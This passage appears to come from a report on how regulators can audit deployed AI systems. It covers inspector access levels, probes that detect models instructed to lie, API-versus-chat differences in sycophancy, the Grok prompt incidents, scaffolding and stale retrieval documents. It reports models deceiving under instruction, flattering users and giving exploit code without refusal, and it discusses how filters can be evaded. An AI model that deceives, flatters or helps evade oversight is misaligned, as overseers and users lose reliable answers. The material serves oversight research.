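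An inspector who holds the weights would not need such a probe, because they could run the disputed input themselves and compare the answers. The audit simulates an arrangement that most companies would surely prefer, in which the company keeps the model and gives the inspector readings from inside it. This arrangement gives the inspector a reason to want the weights themselves, or at least control over the machine that runs them.

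In the third audit, the language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not those instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Larger probes helped little.

Goyal and colleagues use these results to explain an *exchange rate* between resources. If two combinations of access, queries and computing power give equally good audits, an inspector can trade one for the other. For lie detection, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, though the best result, 0.98, needed both. For substituted answers, there is no exchange rate at the lowest level of access, because the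 probe does no better than guessing however many bare answers it has. For fairness gaps, an inspector could replace internal access with more queries and lose very little.

The rates also varied between language models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on Gemma would give an inspector of Mistral too little access. More worryingly, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. More data often made this worse. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie, which helps little when a model lies for some other reason.

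The first two audits test very small classifiers, each with fewer than 900 parameters and five numerical inputs. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the classifier it was applied to. The researchers also had more than a thousand models with known answers for training their probes, which no real inspector has. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a better method might do more with the same resources. The general pattern seems believable, particularly for fairness, where there is a simple reason for it, but writing the specific exchange rates into a regulation would be a mistake.

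The study also tested no access beyond activations, as none of its probes used gradients or fine-tuned the audited model. Goyal and colleagues cite one experiment that went further, a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues. In that experiment, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the result does not show how much the weights contributed.

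### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had already proposed three levels of access for outsiders who test whether a powerful model is dangerous. They wanted to give companies, evaluators and governments a common way to describe an evaluator's access. They also used the levels to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying the details.

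| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries; versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters switched on or off | System prompt, tools and a list of safeguards; at least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling and the filters' responses | Also sampling settings and detailed evaluation methods; at least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
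| AL3, white-box | Also full activations and gradients, freer fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Also details of training data, the design of the scaffold and full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Exceptional jumps in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" differently from how it is used here, applying it to operators such as the city, which cannot see into the model at all. An agreement that promises an inspector "grey-box access" should therefore list what that access includes.

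Even AL1 is much better than an ordinary customer's account, since it includes the system prompt and model versions that customers never see. None of the levels requires a copy of the weights. An evaluator could do the AL3 tests through an interface while the weights stay with the company. This lowers the risk of theft, but the company still runs the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had so far tried white-box methods only on models with published weights.

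The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fell short of AL1 in two respects. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The comparison is a little unfair because the levels are for testing models rather than investigating incidents, but six days is far less than AL1's 20 working days, and being unable to query the model is a serious handicap.

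Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. Someone who has all the training data but can only query the model may still miss a backdoor, because backdoors are rare and hidden. More of one kind of access may still make up for less of another when a regulator is looking for a fairness gap, which shows up in ordinary answers. A regulator should therefore decide what it is looking for before it negotiates access.

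### Running the weights or using the service

The inspector does not have to negotiate for access to the weights of an *open-weight* model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone may download, use and modify, outside the developer's own app or API. The inspector can either run the weights or test the developer's service.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, rather than querying a service run by Z.ai or another company. It warned that tests of those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

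CAISI tried to make its copy resemble the service. It used the 8-bit version because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, suggested that Z.ai served that version. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Comparing scores can reveal a badly configured copy, but it cannot prove that the copy matches the service, because different models can have similar scores. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another company's model, scored 90.

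The choice matters most for the findings on safeguards. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with the same filters that the public gets. It tested the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run on a user's own machines. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws. This result is useful to a company considering installing the model, and to anyone worried about hackers who download it. It is much weaker evidence about Z.ai's own service, where filters may block some of the same requests.

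CAISI also made little use of what the weights allow. In all its published tests, it gave the model text or tasks and scored what the model did, which an inspector could do through a service. CAISI notes that users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but it did not test any version altered this way. Its safeguard results therefore show how easily prompts alone can get harmful help from GLM-5.2, and somebody who altered the weights could get more. Holding the weights did let CAISI control the settings and keep its unpublished test questions private.

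Running the weights can also show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the service built on it. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI had run the weights locally, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), so the bias appeared to come from the model rather than from filters on DeepSeek's website. A test of the website alone could not have shown this, though it might have found more censorship if the website had its own filters.

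A regulator with a faithful copy of a model can still disagree with the developer about its ability. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, again on its own rented hardware, it reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond score but reached a different conclusion about the model's general ability. DeepSeek's figures placed the model about two months behind American models, while CAISI's placed it about eight months behind. The model scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 44 per cent against 60 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test. The disagreement therefore most likely comes from the choice of tests rather than a fault in CAISI's copy.

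Weights are sometimes published too late for inspectors to use in an assessment. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights were available. Because of the way the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, intended to test the model on the same basis as other open-weight models once it could get the weights.

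The Kimi assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's assessment that month gave it 21.4 per cent. If the weights were the same, the difference must come from how the institutes ran or scored the test, or from chance.

In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks. Axios (2026) reported that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards. During that time, an inspector without Z.ai's cooperation could have sampled only the service.

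## System prompts, filters and routing in chat products

An inspector who samples the service examines what the public gets, but a chat window is slow to test and doesn't show how the system produced an answer. Testers therefore often query the model through an API and assume that the results also hold for the chat product. Two studies from 2026 compared the two routes, and both found that API results often did not hold for the chat product.

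### How each layer changes the answer

The system prompt and personalisation both add text to the model's input. A chat product with a memory may insert notes from earlier conversations, and users can often set preferences, so a one-line question may reach the model inside several pages of text. In the invented benefits case, the contractor rewrote the system prompt on 27 March to ask for shorter answers. A shorter answer could easily omit the sentence telling a claimant to check the deadline on her refusal letter, even if her question and the model's weights stayed the same.

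Routing changes which model receives the text. Suppose the city's chatbot sent 80 per cent of questions to a model that gets 2 per cent of deadlines wrong, and the rest to a cheaper one that gets 12 per cent wrong. The public would get a wrong deadline 4 per cent of the time, but an inspector who tested only the better model would report an error rate of 2 per cent.

Filters do not change the model, and an inspector who has a copy of a filter can test it separately by feeding it text and counting what passes. A system prompt has no effect without a model, so the inspector has to test the two together.

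Neumann and Singh (2025), in *Caught in the Cascade*, call these parts "middle layers" and argue that audits miss them by examining either the model or the finished application. Their example is an imaginary mental-health chatbot. A user writes that she feels overwhelmed. The memory adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the therapy guidelines then trigger a workplace counselling procedure, and the safety filter escalates the case as possible burnout. An audit of the model would show that it can recognise distress, and an audit of the application would show what help it offers, but neither would show how a passing complaint became an urgent case. Neumann and Singh accept that the escalation may be appropriate, but nobody can judge that without knowing how it happened.

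Layers can also override each other. Neumann and Singh describe OpenAI's "chain of command", in which the company's instructions outrank those of the developer who builds on the model, and the developer's outrank the user's. The city's contractor could write a clear prompt and still not get what it asks for, because of a rule it has never seen. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that the parts of an AI supply chain often blend into each other and change while the system runs. Good results for each part may therefore not mean a good result for the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which deals mainly with the large model companies, recommends assessing particular deployments alongside any audit of the model's developer.

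Neumann and Singh offer an argument rather than measurements. How far the layers spoil a sample is a matter for experiment.

### The same questions by API and by chat

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first large controlled comparison of chatbot interfaces and APIs, reported in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They matched each of seven chat systems to the closest model available through an API. The systems were GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the Fast and Thinking modes of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

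The researchers used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover general ability, such as school science and arithmetic. For these six, the researchers used 858 questions chosen to represent the full 28,659. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and AA-Omniscience tests expert knowledge. AITA tests for sycophancy, here the tendency to side with whoever is asking, and is named after an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

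Between March and May 2026, the researchers asked each system every question five times through the chat window and five times through the API. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the same prompt to both within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to fall between the two. The researchers used a new browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question, and kept to one subscription plan and one network for each company. They switched off memory, other personalisation and tools such as web search. Gemini's search cannot be switched off, so they asked the model not to use it, in both the chat window and the API. They stripped the formatting from the chat answers and marked both sets the same way.

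On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in chat, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven scored lower in chat, and the gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Chat answers were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time in chat and 96.9 per cent through the API.

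The largest gap between API and chat scores was on AITA. Each item describes a personal dispute twice, once with the writer in the right and once rewritten to put the writer in the wrong. A system fails an item if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 through the API and 44.2 in chat, a gap of 28.4 points. It sided with the writer both times in about 27 per cent of disputes through the API and 56 per cent in chat. A regulator worried about flattering chatbots could have passed Haiku on the API score and failed it on the chat score. Chat scores can also be higher than API scores. GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in chat on BBQ, AITA and HellaSwag, a test of finishing everyday descriptions sensibly.

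Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark and compared the two orders. The rank correlation averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That average makes the disagreement look more serious than it is. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, but nearly all the scores there lay between 92 and 96, so small differences could change the order. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63, it was 0.96. An inspector usually needs to know whether one product meets a standard, and for that the gaps on individual tests matter more than the ranking.

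The researchers also compare the change of route to going back a full model version. The average gap between API and chat was 5.0 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark. The comparison is somewhat weak because the newer version scored slightly lower overall.

### Trying to rebuild the chat product

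Adding system prompts did not close the gap, although they were the obvious explanation for it, since an API request has none unless the customer adds one. Wang and colleagues took publicly circulated prompts for five of the systems and placed them before the same questions. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, moved only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The individual gaps that the paper lists for these five systems average about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the researchers must have calculated the headline figures in some other way.

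Their effect varied a great deal from case to case:

| System and benchmark | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

On WinoGrande, which asks who or what a word in a sentence refers to, the system prompt brought Gemini's API score almost exactly to its chat score but left most of the gap between GPT 5.4's two scores. The prompt made Claude Opus less sycophantic through the API, although the chat product is more sycophantic than the API. GPT 5.3 Instant lost 25 points with the prompt on a test where chat did better than the API. The prompts' one regular effect was to make the API's answers about as inconsistent as those in chat.

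The researchers then tested the other settings that API customers can change, using four models and two benchmarks. Changing how randomly the model chooses words had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how much the model reasons before answering had a significant effect in one of eight tests, where accuracy changed by 2.2 points.

That leaves hidden routing, filters, the serving software and the model itself. The study's most serious limit is that nobody outside the companies could confirm that both routes served the same *checkpoint*, or saved version of the weights. If ChatGPT runs a slightly different checkpoint from the API, some of the gap comes from the model and not from the layers around it. Statistical tests can sometimes detect a substituted model, but the study did not run any such test.

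The circulated prompts are also a weak substitute for the real ones, since they may be old or incomplete. Even an accurate copy may carry less authority in an API, where the customer's instructions rank below the company's own. The real prompts might therefore close the gap even where these copies did not. The researchers tested one plan per company, used exam-style questions rather than conversations, and kept memory off. Users with months of stored history could be getting responses that differ more from the API's than the researchers measured.

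An API account plus a system prompt may therefore differ from the chat product, even when the company supplies both in good faith. Unlike the researchers, an inspector with legal powers could require the company to identify the checkpoint and hand over the current prompt. The inspector could then add the prompt, reasoning setting, filters and routing one at a time, comparing the results with the chat product's after each step. If the results still differed after the last step, the company would have left something out or described it wrongly.

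The inspector would need to test the chat product for that comparison, and such testing is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, the 30,000 tries needed to check for a one-in-10,000 answer would take 25 days. Companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the chat window, so a regulator would be wise to settle this with the company first, unless it is working undercover.

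### Conversations about delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to test how a chatbot treats someone who is becoming unwell, which exam questions do little to show. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with odd beliefs, such as that lifts stop at the floor he is thinking of. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and software sent them through the API in the other conversations. Two research assistants then graded every reply for eight behaviours, four good and four bad, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

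GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat product. Its API replies scored an average of 12.70 for bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or giving harmful advice, against 7.40 in chat. In chat it also referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 scored slightly better through the API (1.95) than in chat (2.26), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

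OpenAI described the GPT-5 endpoint, the address the API requests were sent to, as pointing to the "snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so researchers had good reason to expect the API's results to closely match ChatGPT's. Kirgis and colleagues suggest several causes for the differences, including filters, prompts and rounded weights. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT may route sensitive conversations, the kind they were testing, to a different model, and they found no indication that the API does the same.

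The study is small, with 14 conversations for each pairing of model and route, and the two graders agreed only moderately, but the GPT-4o result is large enough to take seriously. It also shows that inspectors cannot simply test through the API and subtract a few points. In Wang and colleagues' study, testing through the API usually made a product look better than it was, whereas here it made GPT-4o look considerably worse. The gap also changes over time, since the GPT-5 endpoint showed far more bad behaviour than good in August 2025 and the reverse by October.

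### Grok in May and July 2025

Neither study could establish which layer was responsible. Elon Musk's company xAI did identify the cause in two incidents involving its chatbot, Grok. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, and people can also talk to it privately.

On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's public chatbot, to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", according to xAI's statement in IT-Online. Grok then kept raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The person responsible had got round xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised tighter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every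 change.

Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction seemed to be the cause, and xAI removed it the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). CBS News quoted Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

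A few days later xAI gave a different and much fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran experiments to find the harmful instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts instead of refusing or answering responsibly. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

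According to xAI, a change of instructions transformed the bot's public behaviour overnight while the model stayed the same. An inspector who had sealed a copy of the weights on 6 July would have had the right model but no evidence of the fault.

The prompt xAI published on GitHub would not have helped an inspector much either. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had also first suspected the "politically incorrect" instruction, but he later pointed out that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. An inspector therefore needs to sample the complete input that the model received, as assembled by the surrounding code. The EU's power to inspect a model's "system state" should cover this input, but a request for "the system prompt" might produce only the published file.

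Outsiders could not test xAI's explanation, because the company removed the old code and rebuilt the system. Willison passes on a good objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, that a small change of prompt does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. Bicking was responding to xAI's first explanation, but his objection applies equally to the second. The instructions may have set off the behaviour, but the weights made it possible. An inspector could examine this by giving the same three lines and the same posts to several other models. If those models stayed civil, xAI could hardly attribute the behaviour to the instructions alone.

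The name "Grok" also covered more than one service. xAI froze the public account on the evening of 8 July, but people could still use the private tab, KEYT reported. SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself on GitHub, publishes prompts there for both the chat assistant and the bot on X. An inspector who tested the private tab might have missed the fault, so the inspector's notes should record the date and which version of the service the sample came from.

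### Who should see the prompts and filters

Publishing every prompt seems an obvious remedy after these incidents. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, had given a good, simple reason for it in a post he later deleted, which was that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes that a regulator might miss. Willison could spot the missing lines only because xAI had published a history of its prompts. Later that July, xAI found that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and fixed this with a new instruction that anyone could read.

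Publishing a prompt may help people get round it. An attacker who knows the exact rules can look for cases they fail to cover or write a message that seems to cancel them. The Government Digital Service kept its prompts private for this reason, and its testers' evidence deserves more weight than a general preference for openness. But secrecy protects less than companies might hope. Wang and colleagues found circulated prompts for five of their seven systems, so determined attackers may already have a usable copy. They could not tell how accurate these prompts were, so researchers cannot be sure of having the right one.

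Filters are more dangerous to publish. Someone with a working copy can try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through, without the company seeing the failed attempts that might have alerted it. Publishing a list of blocked terms or the exact score at which a filter acts would also make evasion easier. The public can reasonably know what kinds of content a company filters and how often the filter makes mistakes. The filter itself is better left to inspectors, who can test it on the company's premises or under a duty of confidence.

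The case for publishing system prompts is strongest for general chat products, where a few lines can change what millions of people are told about politics. It is weaker for the city's chatbot, provided that the inspector can get every version on request. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its chat products, in an archive going back to July 2024. This seems to conflict with the existence of xAI's public collection, unless he no longer considered it a reliable record of what Grok receives. In July 2025, he had criticised xAI for updating the collection by hand and suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An inspector could ask a company to send each new prompt privately and automatically when it goes into use.

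## Scaffolding, tools and retrieval corpora

A complete history of a chatbot's prompts would still leave out much of what happens in agents, products that take several steps before they answer. An agent may search documents, look up a record, run a program and try again when something fails. The scaffold, the code around the model, runs these steps and determines much of what the model can see and do.

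### The agent's loop

Suppose the city lets its benefits chatbot open claimants' files, and a claimant asks whether she still has time to appeal. The scaffold first builds the *context*, the text the model will receive. This includes the system prompt, a description of the available tools and as much of the conversation as fits. If the conversation is long, the scaffold may cut or summarise the earliest messages, which could remove the date of her refusal letter.

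The model then writes a request to open her file, because it cannot open the file itself. The scaffold checks that the request has the right format and that the model may use this tool, then calls the city's case system. The case system returns a long record, and the scaffold controls how much of it is added to the context. If it adds only the first 2,000 characters and the refusal date comes later in the record, the model has to answer without the date.

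If the case system does not respond, the scaffold can try again, report the error to the model, or carry on without the file. The same weights could produce the correct deadline, an apology or a guess, depending on what the scaffold does.

The loop ends when the model indicates that it has finished or when the scaffold cuts it off after a set number of steps or minutes. A limit can affect even an agent that never reaches it. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks under different time limits. Anthropic's Claude models stopped on their own after about the same share of the allotted time, whatever the limit, and scored higher when the limit was longer. An inspector who shortens the limit to save money may therefore be testing a worse agent than the public gets.

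The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's scaffold into six parts: what the model can observe, its context, the control loop, its actions, the saved state and the checks on its work. The last two are easy to leave out of a sample because the state may be stored in a separate database and the checks may run in a separate program.

A scaffold can do so much of a task that the model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

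The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores now ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Both changes were necessary because the original scoring gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. An inspector who replaced a product's scaffold with a simpler one could therefore fail a product that works well for its users.

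### How much difference a scaffold makes

Some of the largest scaffolding effects appear in programming tasks. SWE-bench Pro is a set of tasks from real software projects, each with hidden tests that a solution must pass. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of them under SEAL, a standard scaffold, and 55.4 per cent under Anthropic's own Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models under SEAL. The figures come from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment, and Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models.

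Starace (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each attempted questions from GAIA's two easier levels under three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting.

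The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold, which did worst with Opus on these questions, had different tools from the other two, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the way the scaffold organised the work. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was only about 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but this did not hold consistently.

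Other tests have found almost no difference between scaffolds. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. It normally uses fairly simple scaffolds, and critics suspected that these limited the models' performance, so METR tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7 per cent of samples, and Codex beat METR's usual scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

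Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a clear advantage over SEAL on SWE-bench Pro but not over ReAct on METR's tasks. Differences in the tasks and the rival scaffolds may be enough to explain this. The old version of SWE-bench Pro also had serious faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks and cut agents off from the internet after one model copied published solutions on 351 tasks. Some of the earlier 9.5-point gap could come from such faults.

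Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between scaffolds explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in results, compared with 2.7 per cent for models and 32 per cent for tasks. The choice of scaffold mainly affected token use, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

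These results are only partly reassuring, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. The scores of Inkling, the weakest model, varied most between scaffolds. Small mismatches also caused 13 runs to fail, because two scaffolds supplied a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grading software used.

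Scaffolding mostly has a small average effect on safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals in 60,112 scored runs. ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce, which splits a question among separate workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

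Much of that drop seems to have occurred because map-reduce usually lost the list of options when it broke up a multiple-choice question, so the workers answered an open question instead. Even with no scaffold, changing the question format moved scores on most of the benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras also tried a scaffold that gave every worker the whole question. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers passed both with and without it. With open questions, 837 passed with it and 843 without.

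However, an average doesn't much help an inspector who has to judge one product. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same questions.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far two scaffolds would agree on which models are best. With a very large number of tasks, their measure of *inter-scaffold reliability* comes to

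R = V_model / (V_model + V_fit)

where V_model is how much the models differ on average across scaffolds, and V_fit is how much particular models happen to suit particular scaffolds. If the two are equal, R is 0.5. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not lower R, because the order stays the same. Estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. They are rough, since most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were far more dependable, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994.

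Hardy and colleagues conclude that how well a model suits its scaffold is noise when evaluating the model, but part of what is being measured when evaluating the finished product. The inspector of the city's chatbot therefore needs the contractor's own scaffold, in the release that was running on 3 March, and does not need to know how the model would perform in another. The AI Office, examining a model that many companies will build on, should try several scaffolds. Adding questions would not make up for using only one, since Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

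### How retrieval works

The scaffold often gets its facts from a retrieval corpus, such as the city's web pages. Software first splits each document into passages, because whole documents would fill the context with irrelevant text. If a split puts a deadline in one passage and its exception in the next, the model may receive only the deadline.

An *embedding model*, a separate neural network, then turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the *index* stores these lists. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list too. If q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage, a common measure of their match is (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. Many systems combine this with a score for shared keywords. The software takes the few highest-scoring passages,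 sometimes reorders them with a second model, and inserts them into the context with an instruction about how to use them.

An inspector needs both the corpus and the version of the index that was in use. With the corpus alone, someone has to split and index it again, and may do it differently. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and co-authors, 2025) compares searches of the same 5,000 documents using three embedding models. For the same question, any two models shared on average only 43 to 54 per cent of their top 50 results. An index alone is also not enough, because its lists of numbers are not readable text and somebody may have edited the source pages since it was built.

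The date matters as well. Wang and Tallent's team indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 searches, then added about 1,980 more documents and repeated the searches. On average, about 20 per cent of the original top 50 results dropped out, roughly as expected, since the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection. The remaining results kept their exact order. When a chatbot inserts only five passages, each change matters more than in a list of 50, and one new page could push out the passage with the right deadline.

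However, searches were perfectly repeatable when the researchers changed nothing. A frozen search should therefore be easier to reproduce than the model's answer, provided the contractor saves everything it depends on: the text of the passages, the rules for splitting them, the index, the exact embedding model, the ranking settings and the template that inserts the results. *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (2025) suggests a check for a rebuilt index. If the share of relevant documents among the top ten results changes by more than 1.5 percentage points, someone should check whether the splitting or the embedding model has changed. The corpus may contain confidential documents, which would restrict where the inspector can keep it.

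### The outdated page on appeals

In the benefits case, the log gives only the titles of the retrieved pages. An inspector who opened the appeals page on 20 April would find the correct deadline and might blame the model for misreading it. But the city's publishing software has kept the earlier text, which gave the deadline as two months and was corrected on 12 March.

The inspector can now ask the model the claimant's question with the old passage, with the corrected one and with none. Each version needs many runs because the answers may vary. If the model usually answers "two months" with the old passage and "one month" otherwise, the old passage is very probably the cause. If it also answers "two months" with no passage, the old passage only confirmed a mistake the model would have made anyway.

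Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where an official source had changed its answer. They took only the questions a model answered correctly without any document, then counted how often an outdated document led the model to answer incorrectly. This happened 30 per cent of the time for a Llama model and 37 per cent for a Qwen model. When they told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent.

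The higher rates are probably the better guide for a public service, since its operator is likely to tell the model to rely on official pages, as the Government Digital Service does. The models also followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. Telling a chatbot to rely on official pages therefore makes it repeat their errors as well as their correct information. A stronger model offers little protection. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

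Putting dates on the documents made little difference. But when Ahmed and colleagues added explicit notes on when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases they tried. A sample of the corpus should therefore keep any such notes, because a plain-text copy without them could make the system look worse than it is.

Publishing a correct page may not solve the problem if the old one stays in the index. *HoH* (2025) reports that the search methods it tested returned outdated passages more than half the time. The index may also lag behind the website. If the city's contractor rebuilt the index weekly, a claimant who asked on 13 March could still have received the old deadline, even though the website already showed the correct one.

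### Documents and dangerous requests

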